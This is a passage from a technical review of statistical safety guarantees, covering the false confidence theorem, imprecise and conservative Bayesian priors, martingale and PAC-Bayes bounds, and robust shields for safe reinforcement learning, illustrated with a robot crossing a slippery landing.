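
### The false confidence theorem

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that the problem is not limited to badly chosen priors. Their theorem covers any method that turns data into an ordinary probability distribution with a bounded density. For any true parameter value θ, any α and any probability p below 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ but receives posterior probability of at least 1 − α in at least a share p of datasets. The claim that the parameter lies in A is false, yet when α is small and p is close to 1, the method almost always supports it strongly.

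For a large enough number η, the posterior density stays below η everywhere in a share p of datasets. In those datasets, a neighbourhood of θ with volume α/η has posterior probability at most α. The false claim that the parameter lies outside this neighbourhood therefore has posterior probability at least 1 − α.

A false claim can have high posterior probability without doing harm. If the robot's true chance of falling is 0.2, the claim that the chance lies outside the interval from 0.199 to 0.201 is false, but it has probability 0.993 under the Beta(3, 10) posterior. Nobody would base a decision on that claim. Carmichael and Williams (2018) say in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* that the existence of such claims is no immediate cause for concern, and they look for cases where it matters in practice. They find the worst cases when the quantity of interest is a non-linear function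 of several parameters. In one example, the quantity was a ratio of two means, with a true value of 10. With 100 observations for each mean, the posterior probability that the ratio lay between 6 and 14 was at most 5 per cent in over 80 per cent of datasets.

Balch and colleagues are concerned with satellite collisions. An operator estimates how far apart two satellites will pass, and they collide if the distance is less than their combined radius R. If the tracking error has standard deviation 10R in each direction, the posterior probability of a collision can never exceed 0.5 per cent, even when the best estimate is a direct hit. The operator is therefore at least 99.5 per cent confident of safety on every pass, including those that end in a collision. This minimum confidence rises as the tracking data get worse.

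A lower alarm threshold helps only up to a certain size of error. A NASA team treated collision probabilities above 0.00044 as high risk. That threshold catches about 91 per cent of impending collisions when errors are 10R, about 65 per cent at 20R, and none above roughly 34R.

A Bayesian can answer that the 99.5 per cent figure may be right. Most pairs of satellites with such poor tracking data do miss each other, and if the true distances follow the prior distribution, the stated probabilities match the frequencies over all passes. The theorem does not contradict this average, because it holds the true distance fixed and so concerns coverage for each model. Both sides can accept the arithmetic but disagree about which cases an operator should count. An alarm is useful mainly in the cases that would otherwise end in a collision.

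Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept the diagnosis for satellites but blame the combination of a vague prior on the coordinates and a non-linear function of them, the distance. They propose a confidence distribution, which looks like a posterior but has correct coverage by construction. They simulated two satellites that were barely on a collision course. The confidence distribution wrongly gave more than 95 per cent confidence in a miss for only 5 per cent of datasets, whatever the noise. The flat-prior posterior made this error more often as the noise grew. They add that well-informed operators already use the collision probability to pick out dangerous passes and do not treat a low value as a guarantee.

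In reply, *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Martin, Balch and Ferson, 2021) shows that confidence distributions have the same weakness for two-sided claims. If the true distance is 2, the false claim that it is below 1.5 or above 2.5 tends to get high confidence. The reply concedes that a satellite operator needs only one-sided claims, for which the method is reliable. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) objects that the theorem doesn't apply to this confidence distribution, which puts positive probability on a distance of exactly zero and so has no bounded density. It also argues that only false claims of practical interest should count.

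That last point seems right for safety claims, and later work by one of the theorem's proposers makes it possible to say which claims are affected. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, grants that the original result only shows existence and is in a sense "obvious". For a Gaussian posterior under a flat prior, he reports that linear claims are safe. This is good news for the VaR operator and RSVF, which need only linear claims about the transition probabilities. He then proves that false confidence affects a claim that is the complement of a curved convex set with the true parameter on its boundary. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.)

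Some accident probabilities have this shape. Suppose the robot is hurt only if it slips, with probability p₁, and then misses the handrail, with probability p₂. The models in which p₁p₂ exceeds a given level form a convex set, so the posterior puts too much probability on the accident probability being below its true value. A 95 per cent upper bound on p₁p₂ therefore fails more than 5 per cent of the time. If either event alone would cause the accident, the models in which the accident probability is below a given level form the convex set instead, and the bound fails less often than stated.

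The discrepancy for the robot is small. When the standard deviation of each estimate is 30 per cent of its value, as it is with about eleven observed events, the bound on p₁p₂ fails in roughly 7 per cent of datasets instead of 5. The discrepancy is much larger for the satellites because their tracking error is many times larger than the region in which they collide.

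## Ways to make the guarantee depend less on the prior

After 100 crossings without a fall, the exact binomial bound on the fall rate is 0.0295. No rule that computes a bound from the log alone can give a lower one here and still have 95 per cent coverage. If a rule gives b for this log and the true rate is just above b, the bound is wrong whenever the log contains no falls. This happens with probability (1 − b)¹⁰⁰, which is at most 0.05 only if b is at least 0.0295. An owner who reports 0.0027 from a Beta(1, 999) prior has therefore given up coverage, however good the prior is. A remedy can either restore coverage by giving up the low bound or keep a low bound that depends on weaker beliefs than a full prior.

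### One imaginary fall

A matching prior gives credible bounds that have the stated coverage, at least approximately. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, recounts Thatcher's 1964 result for events with two outcomes. Upper credible and confidence limits agree only under a Beta(1, 0) prior, and lower limits agree only under a Beta(0, 1) prior, so no single prior matches both.

The Beta(1, 0) prior adds one imaginary fall and no imaginary safe crossings. After 100 safe crossings, the posterior is Beta(1, 100), and its 95 per cent upper limit is 0.0295. The uniform prior also adds one imaginary safe crossing, so its bound of 0.0292 is slightly too low.

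The same method works for the robot's ten attempts at cutting across. With pseudo-counts of 0, 1 and 0 for corridor, fallen and dock, the posterior is Dirichlet(3, 3, 5). If the robot always cuts across, its chance of ever falling has a Beta(3, 5) posterior with a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.66, compared with 0.60 under the uniform prior. The 0.66 limit is the exact binomial bound for two falls in the seven attempts that ended in a fall or at the dock, so its coverage is at least 95 per cent.

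However, the planner has to know in advance which outcome is the worst, and in a larger MDP that can depend on the policy. A zero pseudo-count also rules out any outcome missing from the log, except the one that received the imaginary observation.

### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

The statistician Peter Walley proposed keeping all the ways of assigning the imaginary observations. His imprecise Dirichlet model contains every Dirichlet prior whose pseudo-counts add up to a fixed number s. Bayes' rule updates each of them separately. If an outcome occurred a times in n attempts, its posterior mean ranges over

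a/(n + s) to (a + s)/(n + s).

The lower end of the range comes from giving none of the s pseudo-counts to that outcome, and the upper end from giving it all of them. After two falls in ten attempts, the range for the chance of falling is 0.18 to 0.27 with s = 1 and 0.17 to 0.33 with s = 2. Before any attempts, the range is 0 to 1. Bernard describes s as the number of observations needed to halve the width of this initial range, and gives 1 and 2 as the usual choices.

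Unlike with a flat Dirichlet prior, splitting or merging other states doesn't change the range for the probability of falling, because the formula doesn't contain the number of possible next states.

A range of posterior means does not by itself give a safety bound. In a robust Bellman update over these means, the adversary puts all s pseudo-counts on the least valuable next state. The worst-case value of an action is then n/(n + s) times its value under the observed frequencies, plus s/(n + s) times the value of its worst outcome. With s = 2, a robot that always cuts across gets a worst-case return of 53.8, far above the 5 per cent posterior quantile of about 38. The set accounts for ignorance about the prior but not for the chance that the ten attempts were unrepresentative. Its width also shrinks too fast, as 1/n, while sampling error falls only as 1/√n.

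To allow for both, the planner needs a region that is credible under every prior in the set. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) defines such a region by requiring that each distribution in a set give it probability at least 1 − α. Hutter (2009), in *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, derives exact and approximate intervals of this kind for a large class of estimators. For a single chance of falling, the upper limit is the largest one that any prior in the set produces:

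| Data | Uniform prior | Imprecise model, s = 1 | Imprecise model, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 falls in 10 attempts | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| No falls in 100 crossings | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.046 |

The first column puts a uniform prior only on the chance of falling. (The flat prior over three next states gave 0.44 for the ten attempts.) With s = 1, both limits equal the exact binomial ones, so they have full coverage, but the prior no longer contributes anything. An interval MDP built this way guarantees a return of 21.9 for always cutting across, the same as with exact intervals.

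Bernard also reports a theorem of Walley's that extends the coverage to any monotone stopping rule. A rule is monotone if, whenever the owner would stop at some log, he would also stop at the same log with one more observation of either kind. Stopping at the second fall is monotone, but stopping as soon as the bound drops below 0.3 is not, because one more fall could push the bound back up.

An owner with prior knowledge can limit the prior means as well as s. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, try this on a system with four redundant components. Of 36 failure events, 35 involved one component, one involved two, and none involved three or four. The analyst's prior mean for all four failing together is 0.005. With s = 2 the posterior mean drops to about 0.0003, which they reject as learning too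 fast from a zero count. Their objection is reasonable, because at a rate of 0.005 the chance of seeing no such event in 36 is 0.83, so the data are hardly evidence against that rate.

They let s range from 1 to 10 instead, which gives posterior means from 0.00014 to 0.0011. The analyst sets the upper value of s to the number of single failures it would take to halve the upper probability of a multiple failure, and the lower value to the number of multiple failures it would take to halve the lower probability of a single failure. These are sensible numbers to ask an engineer for, but the resulting intervals have no coverage guarantee.

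### Linearly updating intervals

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, bring the same idea to interval MDPs. Each transition starts with a prior interval [L, U] and a minimum and maximum strength, both measured in pseudo-counts. After N attempts in which the transition occurred k times, the limits become

new L = (n·L + k)/(n + N), new U = (m·U + k)/(m + N).

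Normally n and m equal the maximum strength. If some next state occurred less often than its lower limit, n drops to the minimum strength, and if some next state occurred more often than its upper limit, m drops to it. Data that conflict with the prior therefore have more influence.

The engineer who was confident that the landing is safe had a posterior mean for falling that rose only to 3.6 per cent after two falls in ten. If she instead gives prior intervals of 0.10 to 0.40 for staying in the corridor, 0.01 to 0.03 for falling and 0.50 to 0.90 for docking, with strengths from 5 to 100, the observed frequency of falls, 0.2, is above the prior upper limit of 0.03. The new upper limit for falling therefore uses strength 5, while the new lower limit uses strength 100. The resulting interval is 0.03 to 0.14, and its width is a useful warning that the prior is inconsistent with the log.

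But the rule is fragile. If she had set the lower limit for docking at 0.70, the observed 0.5 would have fallen below that limit too, and n would also have dropped to 5. The interval for falling would then be 0.137 to 0.143, which is far too narrow after ten attempts and excludes the observed frequency. With only two next states and limits that mirror each other, a conflict always lowers both strengths, so the interval shifts without ever widening.

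The intervals converge to the true probabilities with unlimited data if the MDP stays fixed, but Brorholt and colleagues state that these intervals have no finite-sample guarantee, unlike the Hoeffding intervals that Suilen and colleagues also tested. Coverage can get worse with more data. With the default settings (nearly vacuous prior intervals and strengths of 5 to 10), a single update on 10,000 attempts gives an interval 0.001 wide. If the true probability is 0.25, this interval contains it in about 9 per cent of datasets.

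The method is fast and adaptable. Suilen and colleagues compared it with Hoeffding intervals, point estimates and an established learning algorithm on benchmarks that included aircraft collision avoidance and a slippery grid. It was the first to find an optimal policy in every environment, and its predicted returns were usually but not always below the true ones. With a cap on the strengths, it could also recover after the transition probabilities suddenly changed, a situation in which a Hoeffding guarantee has no meaning.

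### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Software engineers who certify protection systems for nuclear plants can also defend a few statements about a failure rate but not the whole shape of a prior. Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference for this problem in 2011. The assessor states only those few beliefs, and the method reports the most conservative result over all priors that agree with them, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) notes the method's later use for autonomous vehicles.

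Suppose the landing's owner won't defend the whole Beta(1, 999) prior but will defend one consequence of it, that the fall rate is at most 0.003 with probability 0.95. After 100 safe crossings, he wants to claim that the rate is at most b. The prior least favourable to that claim puts its 0.95 at exactly 0.003, where a safe log is least probable within the allowed range. It puts the other 0.05 just above b, where a safe log is as probable as it can be while the claim is false. Solving for b gives the second row:

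| What the owner assumes | 95% bound | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Beta(1, 999) prior | 0.0027 | 0.0042 |
| Only that the rate is at most 0.003 with probability 0.95 | 0.0030 | 0.019 |
| Nothing (exact binomial) | 0.0295 | 0.045 |

At the 95 per cent level, the result is just the belief the owner put in. At the 99 per cent level, the data affect the result, and the bound is more than four times the one from the full prior. That factor measures how much the shape of the Beta distribution contributed to the full-prior bound, beyond the belief the owner can defend.

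After a single fall, the bound jumps to 1, because the worst prior can put 0.95 of its probability on a rate of exactly zero, which the fall rules out, and the remaining 0.05 near one. This makes the method much safer when the stated belief is wrong. If the true rate is 0.01, the 95 per cent bound fails only for logs without falls, so its coverage is 63 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent for the full prior. There is still no guarantee for each true rate, only for populations of landings in which the stated belief holds.

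*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves the general problem for the claim that the next m uses will all succeed. The assessor's beliefs are the probabilities that the failure rate lies in each of several ranges, and the worst prior again puts each range's probability at a single point. To avoid the collapse after a failure, the assessor needs at least three ranges and strong evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

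They also calculate how much more evidence is needed when the assessor specifies less of the prior. With a uniform prior, 4,602 uses without a failure are enough to claim that the next 46 will succeed with probability 0.990. If the assessor keeps only the uniform prior's probabilities for three ranges of the failure probability, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, the claim needs 46,861 uses without a failure. After one failure, the required totals rise to 9,229 uses with the full uniform prior and 52,320 with only the three probabilities. If the upper dividing point were above about two in 10,000, no number of later successes could support the claim after a single failure.

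Salako and Muhammad stress that this conservatism is relative to the claim being assessed. The worst prior for one claim is not the worst for another, so an assessor has to find it separately for each claim. Salako and Muhammad also assume independent uses, and they cite work showing that small departures from independence can matter a great deal. For an MDP, the planner would have to state beliefs about every transition that affects the claim.

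### What simulations and predictive checks can miss

A planner who keeps an ordinary prior can at least measure coverage by picking a true model, generating many logs from it, computing the bound for each log and counting the failures. This test can find poor coverage only at the true models the planner tries. If the owner draws 1,000 fall rates from his own Beta(1, 999) prior, the chance that even one of them exceeds 0.01 is about 4 per cent. Coverage will average 95 per cent, as it does for any prior when the true models are drawn from that same prior, so he will learn nothing about whether his prior is right.

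Testing rates just above the intended bound is better. At a rate just above 0.0027, 76 per cent of logs with 100 crossings contain no falls and give a bound that is too low, so coverage is 24 per cent. In an MDP, the equivalent is to look for models whose accident probability slightly exceeds the claimed limit and which tend to produce logs that look safe, though nobody can test all of them. A simulator is also built on the planner's assumptions about which states exist and whether the floor stays the same from day to day.

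A prior predictive check computes how probable data like the actual log were under the prior, before it was updated. The check works well for the engineer's prior of (18, 2, 80), under which the probability of two or more falls in ten attempts is only 0.022. That should make her reconsider the prior.

The check is much weaker for rare events. Under the Beta(1, 999) prior, the probability of at least one fall in 100 crossings is 0.09 and the probability of at least two is 0.008, so a check at the 5 per cent level flags the prior only when there are two or more falls. If the true rate is 0.01, 26 per cent of logs contain that many falls, but the credible bound is wrong in nearly all logs.

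For events that have never happened, the check favours overconfident priors. A log of 100 safe crossings has probability 0.01 under a uniform prior, 0.91 under Beta(1, 999) and 0.999 under Beta(1, 99999), so an owner who picked the prior that best predicted the log would pick the last one. A log without falls can never be evidence against a prior under which falls are practically impossible. The check also can't be applied to an action that the robot has never tried.

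### Martingale bounds

The confidence sequences described earlier use a prior, but their guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong. They discard a candidate rate p once the log's probability averaged over the prior is at least 20 times its probability under p. The table shows the results for 100 crossings with two priors, and adds a log with five falls to show what happens when the Beta(1, 999) prior is badly wrong.

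| Upper limit on the fall rate | No falls | Five falls |
|---|---|---|
| Credible bound, Beta(1, 999) | 0.0027 | 0.0095 |
| Exact binomial, fixed sample size | 0.030 | 0.10 |
| Martingale, Beta(1, 999) | 0.030 | 0.24 |
| Martingale, uniform prior | 0.073 | 0.16 |

When the prior predicts the log well, the martingale bound is almost as low as the exact bound, and it lets the owner stop whenever he likes. That is about the best possible result for a log with no falls. When the prior predicts the log badly, the martingale bound rises to 0.24. The credible bound stays below 0.01, even though the robot fell in 5 per cent of crossings.

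The reason is that the prior appears only in the numerator. If p is the true rate, the probability of the log under any alternative rate, divided by its probability under p, averages exactly 1. A prior-weighted average of these ratios therefore also averages 1, whatever the weights. A bad prior puts most of its weight on rates that make the log improbable, which makes the ratio small for every p, so the owner discards fewer candidates.

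Flynn and colleagues give a formula for linear bandits that shows this trade-off. The squared radius of their confidence set contains one term that grows with the error of the predicted rewards and another that grows with the prediction's uncertainty. A confident prediction shrinks the uncertainty term but makes any error count almost in full. The planner can correct a bad prior along the way by revising the prediction before each round based on the rewards seen so far, but not after seeing the reward it is supposed to predict.

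In an MDP, each state-action pair needs its own ratio. The planner can divide δ among the pairs and use a union bound. It can also multiply the ratios, because their product is also a martingale. Multiplying avoids the union bound but produces a set that isn't rectangular, which makes the robust MDP hard to solve.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

In reinforcement learning, a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy is within ε of the best one (Steier, 2025, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*). PAC-Bayes bounds place a prior over policies or predictors rather than over models of the world. Flynn and colleagues point out that their martingale result is closely related to a PAC-Bayes bound.

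Suppose the owner has recorded 100 independent floor conditions and can replay any walking style on them. He chooses a prior P over styles before looking at the results and any distribution Q over styles afterwards. Let r̂ be the share of falls in the replays, averaged over Q, and r the true share. A standard PAC-Bayes bound guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every Q at once, that

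kl(r̂, r) ≤ [ KL(Q, P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n,

where KL(Q, P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, and kl is the same divergence for two biased coins.

If he settles on one style that never fell in the replays, KL(Q, P) is ln(1/w), where w is that style's prior weight. With δ = 0.05, the bound on its fall rate is 0.065 if w is one half, 0.12 if it is one in a thousand and 0.18 if it is one in a million. A poor prior only loosens the bound, because P only divides the permitted failure probability among the styles in advance, and any division is valid.

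The bound requires independent test conditions and replays that are accurate for styles the robot has never used. Steier notes that when a dataset doesn't cover the states a target policy visits, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions, and this is true for any choice of P.

### The worst model with enough posterior weight

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an idealised Bayesian agent that maximises its worst-case reward over a set of models with high posterior weight. The agent can defer to a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe. They prove that if the agent is pessimistic enough and its model class meets certain conditions, then with high probability it never causes an unprecedented kind of event. They also prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that it defers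 less and less often.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar reasoning to a guardrail that could reject an AI system's dangerous actions. They search for a hypothesis that is plausible under the posterior and pessimistic about harm, and use it to bound the probability of harm under the true hypothesis.

The posterior weight of the true model equals its prior weight w divided by the ratio used for confidence sequences. By the martingale argument, the probability that this ratio ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's posterior weight always stays above δw, and a planner who keeps every model whose posterior weight is above δ times its prior weight will keep the true one.

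For example, three models of the landing might have fall rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.02 and prior weights of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001. After 100 safe crossings, their posterior weights are 0.957, 0.043 and 0.000016. The first model alone is a 95 per cent credible set, so a planner using credible sets would report a rate of 0.001. If the planner instead assumes that the true model had a prior weight of at least 0.01, the threshold for keeping a model at δ = 0.05 is 0.0005, so he also keeps the second model and reports 0.01. If he allows for a prior weight as low as 0.0001, he has to keep all three and report 0.02.

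The guarantee therefore assumes that the truth is among the models and that the planner knows a lower limit for its prior weight. This is much weaker than requiring the whole prior to be right. But a low threshold also admits pessimistic models. Suppose the planner adds a model, with a prior weight of 0.00001, in which the floor is safe for 100 crossings and gives way on the next. The logged crossings are no evidence against it, and its posterior weight of about 0.000012 is above the lowest threshold, 0.000005. A planner who uses that threshold must keep the robot off the landing. More safe crossings won't change this if, for each one, he also has a model in which the floor gives way on the crossing after it.

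## Credible guarantees for shields while the model is still being learned

If an owner waits for enough data before computing a shield, the robot has to collect those data unprotected. The owner can instead compute a shield from the log so far and recompute it as the log grows. The early shields are based on very few observations, and each one affects which data the robot collects next.

### Computing a shield from uncertain probabilities

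For an interval MDP, the planner works backwards from the end of a fixed horizon. With no steps left, the probability of staying safe, V₀(s), is 1 in a safe state. With h steps left, it is

Qₕ(s,a) = min over p in P(s,a) of Σ p(s′) Vₕ₋₁(s′), and Vₕ(s) = max over a of Qₕ(s,a),

with V fixed at 0 in unsafe states. The shield blocks every action for which Qₕ(s,a) is below 1 − θ. This is the robust Bellman update with safety probabilities in place of returns.

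Suppose the horizon is two steps and the limit θ on the probability of a fall is 0.2. If the robot cuts across, it stays in the corridor with probability 0.40 to 0.50, falls with probability 0.08 to 0.25 and docks with probability 0.25 to 0.52. If it keeps to the wall, it falls with probability 0.05 to 0.10. Cutting across and then keeping to the wall therefore ends in a fall with probability 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.30 in the worst case and 0.08 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.10 in the best case. Brorholt and colleagues give an example with the same range. A robust shield blocks cutting across because the worst case exceeds θ, while an optimistic shield allows it because the best case is below θ. A shield computed from a point estimate of 0.18 would also allow it, even though 0.30 is still plausible.

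A robust shield blocks actions with too little data as well as actions known to be risky. If the true chance of an accident is 0.15 and the limit is 0.20, the shield blocks the action until the upper end of a 95 per cent interval falls below 0.20. This takes about 740 attempts with Hoeffding's inequality and about 250 with exact binomial intervals.

### Three estimators in one learning loop

Brorholt and colleagues trained an agent under a shield that they recomputed every 1,000 episodes. They knew which transitions were possible but not their probabilities, and compared three ways to estimate them: a point estimate with prior weight 10 on every possible next state, Hoeffding intervals, and linearly updating intervals with strengths of 5 to 10.

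These settings greatly affect how soon the shield allows an action. Suppose an action has three possible next states, one of them unsafe, and has never led to the unsafe one. The table shows how many attempts a robust shield that looks one step ahead needs before it allows the action under a 5 per cent limit. The last three rows use a total error probability of 0.1, split equally over all transitions.

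| Estimate | One uncertain action | 100 uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, prior weight 10 | 153 | 153 |
| Linearly updating, nearly vacuous prior | 190 | 190 |
| Hoeffding | 819 | 1,740 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 80 | 170 |
| Credible, flat Dirichlet prior | 78 | 168 |

The first two rows don't depend on the number of actions because neither method aims to be right about all of them at once.

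The five test environments had between 202 and 2,000 states. In the first three, an aircraft had to avoid another that changed altitude at random, an ant had to get around a predator, and an agent had to cross a grid with holes. In the fourth, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding dangerous one, and in the fifth it collected checkpoints near a gravity well. Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times.

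During training, agents in most environments had about as many accidents with the learned shield as with a shield computed from the true probabilities. Unshielded agents were generally less safe, although they also received a penalty for accidents. After training, the unshielded policy had an accident in 40 per cent of episodes on the roads and 99 per cent near the gravity well. With a shield learned using robust linearly updating intervals, the figures were 0 and 4 per cent.

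Hoeffding intervals also prevented accidents near the gravity well, but their average reward there was −2.6, compared with 8.3 for linearly updating intervals. With the point estimate, the ant hardly left its starting area. This is expected from a prior that makes every possible next state equally likely until the agent has tried an action many times.

Robust shields were sometimes less safe than optimistic ones, as in the aircraft task. There, the final policy with a robust shield and linearly updating intervals had an accident in 8.3 per cent of episodes, although θ was 5 per cent. The agent had settled early on a mediocre route. Frequent use narrowed the intervals along it, which made the route look safer than untried alternatives. The shield also rarely found an action that met the limit, so it usually fell back on the actions closest to the safest one.

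No estimator could guarantee safety during training, because the agent chose 5 per cent of its actions at random, without applying the shield. In an episode of 100 steps, the probability of at least one such action is 0.994. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted the random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in the ant and gravity tasks.

### Cautious exploration with a Dirichlet posterior

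Bayesian versions of this idea are older. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, keep Dirichlet transition counts but use only the resulting point estimate. Their agent sees nearby unsafe states and computes the highest probability of reaching one within a few steps, assuming it takes the most dangerous actions after the current one. As it visits a state more often, it looks fewer steps ahead and considers more actions. On a slippery grid, this reduced the share of episodes ending in an unsafe state from 36 per cent to zero, and in Pacman from 53 to 11 per cent. The grid result is hard to interpret as a safety guarantee, because the rule blocked only actions with an estimated risk of at least 82 per cent.

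Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, add the width of the posterior. They approximate the posterior mean and variance of an action's risk and require

mean + √( variance × C/(1 − C) ) ≤ limit.

Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided form of Chebyshev's, then implies that the risk is below the limit with posterior probability at least C, apart from approximation error. The inequality is loose. With a flat prior, an action with three next states needs 104 attempts without an accident to meet a 5 per cent limit at C = 0.95, while 57 are enough with the exact posterior quantile.

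Unlike Hasanbeig and colleagues, Mitta and colleagues assume that the agent takes the safest-looking actions after the current one. Their method accounts for uncertainty about the model, which the earlier method ignores, but it covers only one way the agent might continue instead of all of them. They also lower C towards zero as the agent revisits a state. At C = 0.2, the safety margin is half a standard deviation, and the method formally guarantees only that the limit holds with probability at least 0.2.

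An experiment tested three priors on a 20 × 20 grid with a narrow bridge between unsafe cells. A move went in a random wrong direction 4 per cent of the time. Each prior gave one pseudo-count to every wrong direction and between 1 and 96 to the intended one.

| Pseudo-count for intended direction | Risk limit (%) | Episodes ending in an accident (%) | Episodes reaching the goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
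| 1 | 1 | 27.9 | 33.7 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.1 | 76.9 |
| 96 | 1 | 2.9 | 81.5 |
| 96 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 84.3 |
| No shield, penalty for accidents | – | 66.0 | 27.6 |

The prior with 96 pseudo-counts had exactly the right mean, yet it led to more accidents than the prior with 12. Its estimate of the chance of slipping into a neighbouring unsafe cell was 1 per cent, which met the limit, so the agent regularly walked along the edge. The prior with 12 overestimated that chance at 6.25 per cent, which happened to make the agent safer by keeping it one cell further away. This advantage disappeared when the agent could also move diagonally. Both priors then led to accidents in about 3 per cent of episodes, and the agent using the prior with 12 reached the goal in fewer than 4 per cent.

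### A shield admits many policies

RSVF and the VaR operator bound the return of one policy, using that policy's value function. A shield lets the agent choose its policy, so the safety guarantee must hold for every policy the shield allows.

Suppose a building has 20 shortcuts, each with an independent posterior probability of 0.04 of being too slippery. A shield that checks them one at a time at the 95 per cent level allows them all, because each is safe enough with posterior probability 0.96. The probability that all 20 are safe enough is only 0.44. Gupta's guarantee for the chosen decision doesn't help, because it requires the choice to depend on the true model only through the log, and an agent that keeps learning in the real building breaks this condition. If polished floors are both quicker and more slippery, an agent looking for speed will tend to pick the dangerous shortcuts.

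The planner therefore needs a credible or confidence region for the whole model, not one of the smaller sets.

Even with a credible region, a shield that applies a risk limit at each step can let the total risk exceed that limit. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its Hoeffding-based shield allows only actions after which the agent could still meet the limit. This guarantee assumes that the agent then acts as safely as possible, and it does not count risks already taken. For example, a robot might have to cross ten corridors in a row, each with a safe route and a shortcut on which it falls with probability 0.04. Under a limit of 0.05, the shield allows every shortcut because the robot could take the safe routes from then on. A robot that takes all ten shortcuts falls with probability 0.34.

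Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with a risk budget. The agent starts with a budget equal to the highest accident probability the owner accepts. At every step it assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the worst-case average of these must not exceed its current budget. Suppose the current budget is 0.10 and the worst case for an action is a fall with probability 0.02, staying in the corridor with probability 0.50 and docking otherwise. A fall uses a budget of 1 and docking needs none, so the agent can assign up to 0.16 to the corridor (0.02 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.16 = 0.10). Each state must receive at least the worst-case risk of the safest policy from that state.

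They prove that if the learned set contains the true model, every policy that follows these rules has an accident probability of at most p. They build the set from Clopper–Pearson intervals, but the proof requires only that the set contain the true model, so a credible region would give the same result with posterior probability 1 − δ. Their experiments used an overall confidence of 95 per cent and between 10 and 20,000 samples per action. The robust shields met their safety thresholds, while shields based on point estimates often failed to when samples were small or moderate. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes. Even if none had an accident, that would rule out only accident probabilities above 18 per cent, so the theorem is much stronger evidence for the robust shields than these tests are.

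*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what shields can do even when the model is known. Suppose a robot turns left or right with equal probability and can jump down the stairs on either side, and the owner accepts an accident probability of 0.5. A policy of jumping only on the left or only on the right is acceptable, but a policy of jumping on both sides is not. A shield that sees only the current run cannot tell which of these policies the robot is following, so it must either block an acceptable policy or admit the unacceptable one. The risk budget avoids this problem by requiring the agent to declare in advance how it divides the risk between left and right.

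### Recomputing the shield

The theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues covers one shield computed from one dataset. Brorholt and colleagues compute ten shields in a run of 10,000 episodes, the first from an empty log. With Hoeffding intervals, they divide an error probability of 0.1 among the transitions but not among the updates, so the union bound on the probability of any failure among the other nine shields is 0.9. Dividing by nine as well would widen the intervals by only about 12 per cent in a model with 300 transitions, but it would not fully restore the guarantee, because the agent collects its data adaptively. Confidence sequences would handle both the repeated updates and the adaptive data collection.

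Given the prior and the log so far, the current credible set contains the true model with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, however the agent chose its actions. The probability that all the sets computed during learning contain the true model can be lower. If an owner recomputes a 95 per cent credible interval for one common transition after every 100 attempts, the first ten intervals all contain the true probability in only about 81 per cent of runs.

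It is still possible to bound the expected number of accidents over the whole run. Suppose that at every update, all admitted policies have an accident probability of at most p with posterior probability 1 − δ. The chance of an accident in the next episode is then at most p + δ(1 − p). Expected values add up even when the shields depend on each other, so with p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the expected number of accidents in 1,000 episodes is at most about 60. Ten of these come from the accepted risk p, and the rest allow for a wrong shield. The bound needs no correction for the number of updates, but it assumes that the prior is right and that the agent always obeys the shield.

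*Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (Leung and Paré, 2025) also combines credible claims, though for a single dataset. It uses one credible set for the boundary of the safe region and another for the system's dynamics, and adds the two failure probabilities.

Updating a shield during an episode can make it unsafe even if every version is safe on its own. Suppose the robot that turns left or right starts with a shield that forbids both jumps. If the robot turns left and tries to jump, the shield can be updated to allow only the left jump. This updated shield is acceptable, with an accident probability of 0.5. If the robot turns right, an update that allows only the right jump is equally acceptable. The robot therefore jumps whichever way it turns, and it falls with probability 1. Heck and colleagues prove that this can happen and update their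 shield only between episodes.

*Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* describes a planner that replans at regular intervals, using a credible set of threat types for each location. The planner drops types whose posterior probability falls below one threshold and commits to a single type once its probability exceeds another. Dropped types never return, so the worst-case guarantee no longer holds if the true type is dropped.

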